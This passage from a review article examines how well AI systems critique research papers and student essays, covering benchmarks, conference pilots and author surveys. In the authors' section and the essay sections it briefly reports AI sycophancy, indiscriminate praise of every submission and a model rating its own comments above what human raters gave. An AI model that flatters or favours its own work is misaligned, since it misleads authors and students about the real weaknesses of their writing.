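| Weaknesses both high-order and reasoned | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Questions that point to a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

With the expert prompt (third row), Gemma produced reasoned, high-order criticisms at four times the human rate. Most of the gain over the standard prompt came from adding reasons to the kind of point that Gemma was already making. The share of high-order criticisms rose by only three percentage points, but the proportion of them that gave a reason rose from roughly three in ten to more than nine in ten.

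The reviews also listed fewer weaknesses, about eight each instead of 13, so the number of high-order criticisms per review probably fell from about five to about three.

Stated reasons are useful because an author can check them and reject the criticism if the reasons are wrong. But nobody checked whether the criticisms were right, so the higher argument score isn't evidence that the prompt improved Gemma's judgement. Gemma's questions also became less useful for guiding revision. Someone who reads only the expert-prompt review could easily mistake the change in form for better judgement of the paper's flaws.

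### Counting the flaws that anyone finds

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks the criticisms, although a model does most of the checking. The benchmark, first released in May 2026, covers 600 machine-learning papers from three recent conferences and includes the flaws raised in each paper's human reviews and in reviews by five AI systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite merged the duplicates, compared each flaw with the paper and discarded those it judged invalid. It labelled each remaining flaw critical if fixing it would take new experiments, a revised proof or a change to a core claim, and minor if editing would be enough.

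A reviewer's recall is the share of the pooled valid flaws that appears in their review. This solves one problem with measuring overlap with human reviews, because a model gets credit for a real flaw that every human missed.

Reviewer2 found 64.4 per cent of the critical flaws, while an individual human review found 31.1 per cent. (Phan and colleagues kept Reviewer2's prompts but replaced its original trained models with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.) DeepReview found 34.9 per cent, and the other three AI systems found between 20 and 25 per cent, fewer than an individual human review. A model can also achieve high recall without a specialised system. On a subset of 60 papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 68.5 per cent with a single ordinary prompt, while human reviews found 37.0 per cent.

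Recall against a pool favours long lists because a longer list not only catches more flaws but also enlarges the pool, which lowers the other critic's recall. Suppose a human reviewer and a model each find four real flaws, with one in common. The pool then contains seven flaws, and each critic has a recall of 57 per cent. Now suppose the model writes a longer review with 12 real flaws, two of which the human also found. The pool grows to 14. The model's recall rises to 86 per cent and the human's falls to 29 per cent, although the human review hasn't changed. Mistaken criticisms never enter the pool, so they don't lower the model's recall.

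Phan and colleagues call Reviewer2 a "flaw scanner" and attribute its recall to the volume of its output. An author also normally gets several human reviews, which seldom raise the same flaws. In the pool, 83.6 per cent of human-reported flaws were raised by only one reviewer. A single human review is therefore a low standard for deciding whether a model can replace the whole set.

The size of Reviewer2's lead also depends on the judge model. Phan and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 150 papers with two other judges.

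| Judge model | Critical flaws found by Reviewer2 | Critical flaws found by human reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 61.3% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 44.8% | 31.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 42.5% | 37.4% |

Reviewer2 stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 30 percentage points to five. Recall also shifted towards the human reviews when human experts did the judging. The experts found that Gemini tended not to reject flaws, especially generic ones. This probably helps a critic that makes many broad requests, since Gemini may accept "the method's scalability is untested" as a flaw even if the authors never claimed it would scale.

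For the same reason, the rates of invented flaws are lower bounds. Gemini judged invalid about 3.6 per cent of the flaws reported by Reviewer2 and about 16.2 per cent of those reported by CycleReviewer, another of the five systems. Invalid flaws include fabricated problems, misreadings and unreasonable requests. Reviewer2's low rate suggests that it didn't reach its high recall simply by guessing, but only ratings by experts in the field could show how many of its points were worth making.

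### A good argument for a minor point

A reviewer can argue well for a criticism that is wrong or unimportant. On Yang and colleagues' scale, the mistaken seasonal objection to the library figures would score 5 if the reviewer also answered a likely reply, while the one-line comment about the new building might score 2 or 3. Both would probably count as conceptual, so the councillor couldn't use that label to decide which one to act on.

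In *PRISM*, Phan and colleagues measured how much of each review consisted of supporting reasons and how closely those reasons referred to the paper or to other research. This measure had almost no correlation with the share of critical flaws the review found (*r* = −0.006).

The correlation appears to pool human reviews with those of all five AI systems, which could hide a relationship within each group. Reviewer2 found the most critical flaws but scored low on support, partly because Gemini had trouble dividing Reviewer2's numbered lists into claims and reasons. Even so, readers comparing reviews from different sources can't assume that the better-argued review found the more serious problems.

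Phan and colleagues also tried to measure whether reviewers put critical flaws before minor ones. Every group averaged about 0.97 out of 1, but the scale is lenient. In their worked example, a review that alternates minor and critical flaws, starting with a minor one, scores 0.864. They draw no conclusions from the ranking.

The study concludes that only human reviewers respond to a paper's quality. They found a larger share of the pooled critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by 4.9 percentage points, while no AI system showed a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI system Reviewer2 had a larger difference, 5.8 points, but its recall varied about twice as much from paper to paper, so a difference of the same size was harder to detect. The human reviews had also helped decide which papers the conferences rejected.

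One of the *PRISM* case studies shows what AI and human reviewers can each miss. The paper under review proposes a way of training models to cope with data from unfamiliar sources. Reviewer2 and three human reviewers found 20 valid flaws between them, including only two that both Reviewer2 and a human raised. Only Reviewer2 objected that a derivation treats the gradients of different parameters (the values used to adjust each one during training) as independent, when in practice they are often correlated. A human reviewer, but not Reviewer2, pointed out that the authors claim their method promotes features that stay the same across sources but never measure whether it does. Reviewer2 also complained that the paper didn't adequately explain how much computing the method needs, although the authors report training times for both their method and a standard alternative.

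Gemini labelled all 20 flaws minor, including the unmeasured claim, which seems to need a new experiment. Experts' severity labels for other flaws in the benchmark agreed modestly with Gemini's (kappa 0.35). So even when a study checks whether flaws are real, its severity labels may not reliably show which ones matter most.

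## AI reviews at real conferences and what authors thought of them

Authors know their own papers better than outside raters do, so they are well placed to judge which criticisms matter. In 2023, Liang and colleagues asked 308 researchers about GPT-4's comments on their papers. Of these, 57.4 per cent found the comments helpful, and 82.4 per cent found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. Conferences have since tried AI feedback on a much larger scale, either during review or just before it.

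### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26, a major AI conference, reviewed its papers between August and November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members could use it in their decisions, and authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply to it.

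OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, each with its own prompt and access to the results of the earlier stages:

- Story: does the paper address a real gap in earlier work, and does the evidence support its main claims?
- Presentation: is the paper clear and well organised?
- Evaluations: are the comparisons, data, measures and statistics adequate?
- Correctness: do the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables hold up?
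- Significance: how does the paper compare with closely related published work?

The model could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and mistakes, and revised it. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, and people checked the ones it flagged. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

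Invented references, a well-known fault of language models, were very rare. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations from 100 of the reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

### How people scored the reviews

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each review they saw, human or AI. The organisers received 5,834 responses.

| Respondents | Responses about AI reviews | Responses about human reviews |
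| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |

Authors sent in only roughly one response about an AI review for every 40 papers, and those who responded may not be typical.

Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Nine of the statements allowed a comparison between AI and human reviews, and AI reviews did better on six. The paper's text gives the difference in average score for eight of the nine.

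| Statement about the review | Which did better | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It identified technical errors accurately | AI | 0.67 |
| It raised points I hadn't considered | AI | 0.61 |
| It gave useful suggestions on presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| It gave useful suggestions on research design | AI | 0.49 |
| It was thorough | AI | 0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| It made technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
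| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

The remaining difference, which appears only in a chart, is a smaller advantage for AI reviews, probably on conveying a paper's significance and impact. All nine differences were statistically significant, but even the largest is two-thirds of the distance between "neutral" and "agree".

Respondents thought the AI reviews were better than human reviews at finding technical errors, but also more likely to contain technical errors of their own. Both results could easily arise if the AI reviews made many more points than the human ones, with higher recall and lower precision, though the survey didn't measure how many points each review made.

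In these averages, authors supplied 65 per cent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 per cent of those about AI reviews. If authors judge any review of their own work more harshly than committee members do, combining the groups makes human reviews look worse. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing scores within each group, and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

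### New points and important points

Overall, 53.9 per cent of respondents judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2 per cent didn't. The more specific questions are better evidence of whether the reviews found substantive flaws. Respondents said that AI reviews raised points they hadn't considered, but authors were split on whether the AI review of their paper raised *important* points that the human reviews had left out, with about 34 per cent agreeing and 38 per cent disagreeing.

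Among committee members, 46.6 per cent agreed that the AI review found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 per cent said that the review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

That last figure suggests that few AI reviews convinced a committee member of a flaw serious enough to undermine a paper. It doesn't show how many reviews pointed out such a flaw, because some committee members may have already made up their minds or given little weight to a review labelled as AI.

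The written comments are consistent with this. GPT-5.4 sorted 320 of them by theme, and the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also often complained that the reviews focused on minor issues, were too long, misread papers and showed a shallow grasp of the field. They most often praised the reviews for turning criticisms into advice that authors could act on. One author was impressed overall but found that the review leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

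### The pilot's test with planted flaws

A survey can't show how many flaws the reviews missed, so Biswas and colleagues also built a benchmark called SPECS. GPT-5.4 planted 783 flaws in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, with one flaw in each altered copy. The full system and a model with a single review prompt then each reviewed every altered copy. A judge model gave credit only if the review explicitly identified the planted flaw.

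| Kind of flaw | Single prompt | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The largest gain was on story flaws, which include claims that go beyond the evidence. The story stage alone found 66.7 per cent of them, so almost all of the gain came from asking about story flaws separately. Specific requests led to more flaws being found than general ones, as in the earlier tests.

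The system's significance stage identified 82 of the 154 planted flaws, but the finished reviews identified only 69. This matches the respondents' complaint about priorities, since a model that can't rank its points by importance may drop an important one when it merges its notes.

Many of the planted flaws were weak, however. Two people inspected 35 of them and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should raise and nine were too minor. They disagreed about the other four. Both accepted five of the six story flaws in the sample but only three of the seven significance flaws, so a low detection rate for significance is partly a sign of good reviewing. Biswas and colleagues didn't count false criticisms, so the full system may have made more of them than the single prompt did.

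### Criticising the reviewers

At ICLR 2025, a language model commented on the human reviews instead of the papers (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025; also published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). The system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, read each paper with its review and looked for vague or unjustified criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. By design, it didn't suggest new criticisms of the paper.

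Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. The system classed 2,692 of these as good enough already, and its feedback on another 829 failed automatic quality checks. The other 18,946 reviews received feedback, typically three or four comments. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see it, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. The groups aren't quite alike, because the control group includes reviews that would have needed no feedback. By a model's count, reviewers acted on 12,222 of the 69,836 comments (17.5 per cent).

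Nearly all the feedback was about vagueness in the reviews. The system rarely flagged a reviewer's misreading of a paper, because Thakkar and colleagues allowed it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the mistake.

Two examples show how revisions can differ. One reviewer had objected that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. When the system's feedback prompted the reviewer to explain why the assumption was a problem in this case, the reviewer pointed to earlier work that had gone beyond it, which gave the authors a reason they could check. Another reviewer had complained that a paper on image classification neglected other visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word, which made the comment longer without giving any reason to think the criticism mattered.

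Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these reviews from those whose writers had accepted more than 60 per cent of the feedback, so the result applies to the minority of reviewers who took most of the advice.

Authors wrote 6 per cent longer replies when the system had selected the reviewer for feedback, perhaps because the criticisms were easier to answer. The acceptance rate was 32.3 per cent for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 per cent for the rest, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that a model can get some reviewers to state their criticisms more precisely, but it didn't test whether those reviewers found more real flaws.

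A later trial, at ICML 2026, also found almost no effect on decisions. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some reviewers to a complete ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed models for understanding papers and polishing text. Both policies prohibited using a model to find a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Acceptance rates and scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 6 per cent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, partly because of their length. Many reviewers broke the rules, which made the groups more alike. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted a prohibited use.

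### Feedback before submission

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) criticises a paper before its authors submit it. Google offered it to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in November 2025 and to ICML in January 2026. Both trials used an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and reviewers never saw the feedback. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report participating authors' survey responses in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*.

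| Survey answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback was mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found a theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| It led to new experiments | Not reported | 31% |

The helpfulness figure for ICML is uncertain. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 73.3 per cent, based on 869 responses. It also reports that the last two ICML percentages cover only papers with theory and papers with experiments, respectively.

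At STOC, almost everyone found the feedback helpful, but barely half found it mostly factual. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37 per cent found it helpful without finding it mostly factual. That is reasonable, because catching one serious mistake before submission is worth the time spent on several false alarms. One STOC author described a bug that "evaded us for months" and took seven or eight pages of new material to fix.

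But STOC authors had to recognise the false alarms, and one of their most common complaints was that PAT wrongly declared a proof or argument incorrect. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that these authors, as experts in their fields, filtered out the mistakes and used the rest as a starting point for checking. A student or a small-business owner might not be able to do the same, and high satisfaction among STOC authors doesn't show that they could.

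The figures on repairs are better evidence than the satisfaction ratings, because an author who spends over an hour fixing a proof has probably confirmed that it was flawed. But the repair figures come from Google's own surveys of authors who chose to answer.

PAT also did well on mistakes that researchers had made by accident. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues tested it on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT, the collection of real errors in published and withdrawn papers. PAT, now running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 26, while the same model with a single prompt found 16. The sample is small and entirely mathematical, so it provides little evidence of whether PAT can recognise an overstated conclusion. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since offered the tool to their authors.

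Researchers can also observe what authors do instead of asking them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment run in 2024 on 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. For half of the papers, the researchers emailed AI feedback to the authors, and for the rest they sent nothing. Within a month, the authors who received feedback had posted 12.55 per cent more revised versions than the others, or about five extra revisions per 1,000 papers on top of roughly 40.

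The effect is real but tiny, perhaps partly because many authors never opened the feedback. Some may have revised simply because an email reminded them of the paper. In an exploratory analysis, authors with feedback made somewhat more substantive changes than those without it, while the two groups hardly differed in language and formatting edits. This weakly suggests that authors used more than the surface comments.

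### What authors' ratings can show

Authors can often check a criticism quickly. The councillor with the library proposal could confirm the objection about the new building at once, while an outside rater might have to research it.

But the councillor also wants Sunday opening and may resent the objection that defeats the proposal. A suggestion to replace "no-brainer" is easier to accept and would leave the councillor feeling helped. Praise can have a similar effect. James Zou, one of the researchers behind the ICLR experiment, said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that some of AI's subjective assessments border on sycophancy.

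Authors in the AAAI-26 comparison had other reasons to judge the AI reviews more kindly. Unlike the human reviews, these had no score, which made them less threatening. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that authors also didn't have to answer them point by point. Li once saw an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper, and such a list is much less welcome when the author must reply to every item.

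Authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, so resentment over rejection can't fully explain the ratings. Length may explain part of the difference. Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which a review's length and the paper's score strongly influenced how people rated the review.

Studies at journals give mixed results. Li cites work by Lemberger and colleagues (2026) in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. King and Worthington (2026) describe two other comparisons in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written, and they preferred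 the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The models, fields and raters all differed, so AAAI's result may not apply elsewhere.

A fluent false objection is harder to guard against. If an AI reviewer called the mistaken summer objection "seasonal confounding", the councillor might add an apologetic caveat and rate the review as helpful. Researchers could measure how often this happens by inserting criticisms they know to be false into reviews and counting how many the authors accept. None of these conference trials did so. Authors also can't mark a reviewer down for missing a flaw they haven't noticed themselves.

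Outside scientists who rate single criticisms have no stake in the paper but know it less well than its author does. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) announces a study of both factual accuracy and usefulness, which could show how often reviews have only one of these qualities. NeurIPS is comparing unassisted reviewers with reviewers who can consult a model, either freely or with structured guidance, and area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. Neither study's results seem to have been published yet.

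## Feedback on student essays

The STOC authors could discard the Paper Assistant Tool's false alarms because they knew their subject. Students are less able to do this, and may assume that the comments cover the most important problems. If an essay has no central claim and a model comments only on its sentences, the student may polish the sentences and hand in the essay without adding a claim.

### What teachers and models choose to comment on

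*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers' and models' comments on the same paragraphs. The dataset, FEEDTYPE, contains 1,966 paragraphs, each with one teacher comment, from university courses in composition, English as a second language and fiction. Six models received the whole essay, the paragraph, the marking rubric and any feedback on earlier drafts, and each wrote one short comment on the most important point in the paragraph.

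A Gemini model sorted all the comments into seven types, agreeing fairly well with human labellers (kappa 0.78):

- Task constraints: what the assignment requires, such as a purpose or an audience.
- Concepts: ideas the student needs for the task, such as what a narrative is.
- Elaboration: requests for more detail or development.
- Clarification: passages the reader couldn't follow.
- Mistakes: errors of grammar, word choice, organisation or logic.
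- Praise: approval with no suggested change.
- Other: anything else, including comments that fit several types.

One student's paragraph lists interests the student shares with a twin, from the musical *Hamilton* to superhero series. The teacher liked the details but asked "how do all of these details and ideas work together" to develop a central idea, and who the essay was for. Feedback from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2 Flash called for more varied sentences. Mistral 7B's feedback called for more specific details, although the teacher had praised the existing ones. The student could follow all three models' advice without getting closer to a central idea.

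The table breaks down the comments on first drafts in the composition course into the five main types. LearnLM is a Google model tuned for teaching.

| Source of comments | Task constraints | Elaboration | Clarification | Mistakes | Praise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 29.3% | 23.8% | 8.3% | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10.2% | 53.3% | 9.4% | 27.1% | 0% |
| LearnLM | 16.5% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 21.0% | 0% |
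| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 24.3% | 3.7% | 28.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 4.9% | 40.7% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 76.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 2.2% | 11.0% | 46.9% | 39.8% | 0% |

The teacher commented most often on what the assignment required. For most of the models, the most common comment was a request for more detail, and all but Mistral 7B pointed out mistakes two to four times as often as the teacher did. The figures for Llama are less certain because two of the paper's tables conflict. One implies that Llama made about 340 comments on task constraints across all drafts in this course, while the other lists 210.

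Across all three courses, LearnLM's mix of comments was the closest to the teachers'. Explaining the seven types of comment to the models, with or without examples, made the mix less like the teachers' for five of the six models.

Some of these types mix substantive and surface critiques. "Mistakes" covers both sentence fragments and contradictions, and a request for elaboration might be for descriptive detail or for missing evidence. Many of the texts were also stories or personal essays with little argument. FEEDTYPE is therefore good evidence that these models commented on different things than teachers did, but weaker evidence of how often the models examined the reasoning.

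The study also tested only old or small models. Three of the six had 24 billion parameters or fewer, and the other three dated from 2024 or early 2025, more than a year before the study appeared in September 2026.

### Draft stage and student level

A teacher may want different things from a first draft and a final one. In the composition course, praise rose from 27 per cent of the teacher's comments on first drafts to 38 per cent on revisions and 85 per cent on final drafts. Almousa and colleagues counted a source of feedback as adapting if the share of a given type of comment changed significantly between stages. The teacher's share changed at both steps for five types, and Mistral 24B came closest with three.

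That count makes the models look better than it should, because it ignores the direction of the change. From first draft to revision, the teacher asked for elaboration less often (24 per cent of comments, then 8) and pointed out mistakes more often (11 per cent, then 24). Mistral 24B's requests for elaboration instead rose from 11 to 34 per cent, and its comments on mistakes fell from 40 to 25 per cent. Gemini, LearnLM and Llama also moved in the opposite direction to the teacher on both types. These models were responding to something in the drafts or the earlier feedback, but not as the teacher did.

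The teacher isn't necessarily the right standard, though. One instructor taught both composition classes, so the comparison is with one person's habits. Mostly praising a final draft is reasonable if the student won't revise it, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know whether the essay's main claim was sound.

The same instructor gave stronger and weaker students a different mix of comments. Praise made up 42 per cent of the comments to students with grades at or above the median and 27 per cent of those to the rest. Comments on task constraints made up 18 and 30 per cent. No model showed a significant difference on more than one type of comment. Almousa and colleagues ran 32 such comparisons for the models and found four significant differences, of which one or two could easily be due to chance. The prompt also didn't include grades, so the models had to judge a student's level from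 the writing.

### Comments on argumentative essays

Early comparisons slightly favoured teachers. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) summarises one by Steiss and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-3.5 and 16 trained educators gave feedback on 200 school essays. The educators' feedback scored higher for accuracy, putting essential matters first, clear directions and supportive tone. GPT-3.5 did better only at tying its comments to the marking criteria. The scores for accuracy and priorities are the most relevant to reasoning, but neither separates comments on claims or evidence from other comments.

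*From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue* (Mah, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback from language models with feedback from 12 expert teachers. The models mainly corrected sentences, while the teachers commented at several levels and treated students as writers with choices to make. The study was qualitative, so it did not measure the size of this difference.

The models may have corrected sentences only because nobody told them not to. For the *FOXGLOVE* dataset, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 writing instructors and four models comment on 69 argumentative essays by American high school seniors. The instructions ruled out comments on grammar, spelling, punctuation and sentence structure. Every comment on a passage had to concern the essay's position, claims, evidence, counterclaims or rebuttals.

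Liu and colleagues assigned each essay three of the five topics in advance, the same three for instructors and models. Of the instructors' comments, 40.0 per cent were about claims and 18.1 per cent about evidence. The models' shares were 40.8 and 20.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that people and models attend to similar parts of an argument, but the shared assignments were likely to produce similar shares whatever topics the models would otherwise have covered. The result does show that models will discuss claims and evidence when told to.

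Two other college instructors then rated 105 of the comments, from five essays, without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives their ratings, from 1 to 5, for comments on particular sentences.

| Quality rated | Instructors' comments | Models' comments | Models' lead after adjusting for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of content | 3.71 | 4.35 | 0.24 |
| Specificity | 1.96 | 3.80 | 0.45 |
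| Usefulness for making changes | 2.21 | 3.61 | 0.42 |
| Clarity | 2.85 | 3.42 | 0.12 |
| Tone | 3.35 | 3.17 | −0.03 |

Accuracy of content is the rating closest to a score for judging arguments, because it measures whether a comment is right about the topic it addresses, such as the claim or evidence. The published ratings aren't broken down by topic, so a model could be better on evidence and worse on rebuttals without the averages showing it.

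The models' comments were also much longer, averaging 84 words to the instructors' 35. Liu and colleagues estimated how much the rating rose with each extra word and used this to predict the ratings if all comments had been of average length. Most of the models' lead then disappeared. The adjustment may go too far, though. The longer comments came mainly from models, so the estimated effect of length probably includes some of the models' real advantage. Saying exactly what is wrong with a claim also takes more words than saying that it is weak.

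These figures are weak evidence that models comment on arguments better than instructors do, because there were only two raters, who agreed modestly (kappa 0.36). They are stronger evidence that models can do more than correct sentences. The result may differ from the earlier ones because the models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much newer than GPT-3.5, or because the instructions were much narrower than an ordinary request for feedback.

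Human raters matter in such comparisons. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants comment on short answers in a programming course. Human raters preferred o1's comments on average, although one teaching assistant often wrote the best ones. But when o1 judged the comments, it scored its own higher than the human raters did.

Scoring an argument differs from commenting on it, but it gives some idea of which judgements are hard. In *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and two smaller models on essays from the same large collection that FOXGLOVE draws on. The models scored skills such as evaluating the strength of evidence and avoiding fallacies. A small Llama model trained on human scores did best, and the models did worse on skills whose levels differ only subtly. Peczuh and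 colleagues also cite Seßler and colleagues (2025), who found promising agreement between models' and teachers' essay scores but gaps in the models' sensitivity to particular traits.

### How many comments to give

In FOXGLOVE, GPT-5.2 attached comments to 88 per cent of the average essay and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82 per cent, while instructors marked 43 per cent. If nearly every sentence is highlighted, a student can't tell from the highlighting where the argument is weakest.

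Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026), in *SEFORA*, measured what extra comments do to the match between a model and an instructor. They used the larger collection from which FEEDTYPE's paragraphs come. They split all feedback into single points and had a judge model score each pair of points, one from the model and one from the instructor, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (nearly equivalent). A program then paired the points off, using each at most once, to make the total score as high as possible. If that total is *T*,

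precision = *T* / (4 × the number of points the model made)

recall = *T* / (4 × the number of points the instructor made)

Suppose an instructor's only comment on the library paragraph is about the new building. A model that makes only the same comment scores 1 on precision, recall and F1. If the model adds two unrelated comments, its recall is still 1, but its precision falls to 0.33 and its F1 to 0.5.

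When prompted for only the most important comment on each paragraph, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.27 and an F1 of 0.32. With no limit on the number of comments, its F1 fell to 0.14. None of the 74 combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.4, and F1 fell steeply as the number of comments rose (*r* = −0.84). More comments will lower precision almost automatically, but recall also rose only a little, so most of the additional comments weren't points the instructor had made.

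A low match with one instructor doesn't prove that a model's comments are bad, since instructors don't match each other closely either. In FOXGLOVE, only 17 per cent of the possible pairings of one instructor's comment with another's on the same essay concerned any of the same sentences, compared with 18 per cent for an instructor and a model.

The educational argument for giving students fewer comments doesn't depend on that measure. Chen and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Shute, which concluded that long or complex feedback can overwhelm students. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues cite older research in which poorly targeted feedback did harm. A student with one evening to revise may also start with the easiest comments, and replacing a word is easier than finding better evidence.

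But limiting the number of comments helps only if the model keeps the right ones. In Xi and colleagues' test with planted errors, a limit of three passages would have left out about half of the errors that GPT-5 found.

### Which criticisms models leave out

Models can also omit whole kinds of criticism. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026) reported how seven models assessed 35 lesson plans by groups of trainee teachers in Italy. The prompt included a marking rubric and asked the models to justify their marks and suggest improvements, but didn't ask for praise or any particular kind of criticism. GPT-4o checked each response for nine features, including three kinds of criticism. The table shows how many of the 35 responses contained each kind of criticism, and how many contained questions asking the students to explain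 or reflect.

| Model (September 2024 versions) | Correction of errors | Criticism of content | Criticism of approach or structure | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 30 | 35 | 12 |
| Mistral Large | 5 | 30 | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen2 72B | 5 | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 22 | 30 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 22 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 8 | 26 | 5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0 | 5 | 30 | 10 |

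GPT-4o and Mixtral left out criticism of content in more than three-quarters of their responses, although both nearly always gave advice. Someone who used only one of these models might assume the content was fine because the model hadn't criticized it.

These kinds of criticism aren't clearly separated. Agostini and Picasso use the same Mistral comment, that the students could structure a debate exercise better, as an example of criticism of both content and approach. Another example of content criticism is that a learning objective is too general, which might be fair but is closer to a request for detail than to identifying a broken inference. Nobody reports checking whether the criticisms were correct, and they were about lesson plans rather than essays. Still, the large differences between models are a reason not to assume that a model approves of the content when it doesn't criticize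 it.

### Praise and softened criticism

All seven models praised all 35 lesson plans. Across 834 paragraphs from the composition course in FEEDTYPE, no model wrote more than one comment of pure praise, while the teacher wrote about 300. Most of the difference between the two model results probably comes from the prompts and how praise was counted.

Agostini and Picasso counted a response as containing praise if it had even one approving remark, such as GPT-4o's "Excellent work on structuring your intervention clearly and logically". Almousa and colleagues counted a comment as praise only if it suggested no change. Their prompt also asked for one constructive comment and told the models not to list strengths and weaknesses. Gemini still began one comment with "You're making an interesting connection" before criticising the paragraph. So neither study shows how often language models naturally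 praise student work.

Teachers have good reasons to praise. They can use specific praise to show students what to keep, since a student who revises in response to criticism may cut the best part of the essay. One instructor in SEFORA highlighted especially effective passages in pink, separately from those that needed work. Criticism can also discourage students, particularly when it comes without advice on how to improve.

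Objections to praise are mostly about indiscriminate praise. Agostini and Picasso cite Hattie and Timperley (2007), who argue that generic praise draws students' attention away from the work, and Lipnevich and colleagues (2023), who suggest that praise can help or harm motivation. The harm seems to come mainly when teachers praise a student's ability instead of effort or process. If a model praises every submission, students also can't use its praise to tell a sound argument from a weak one.

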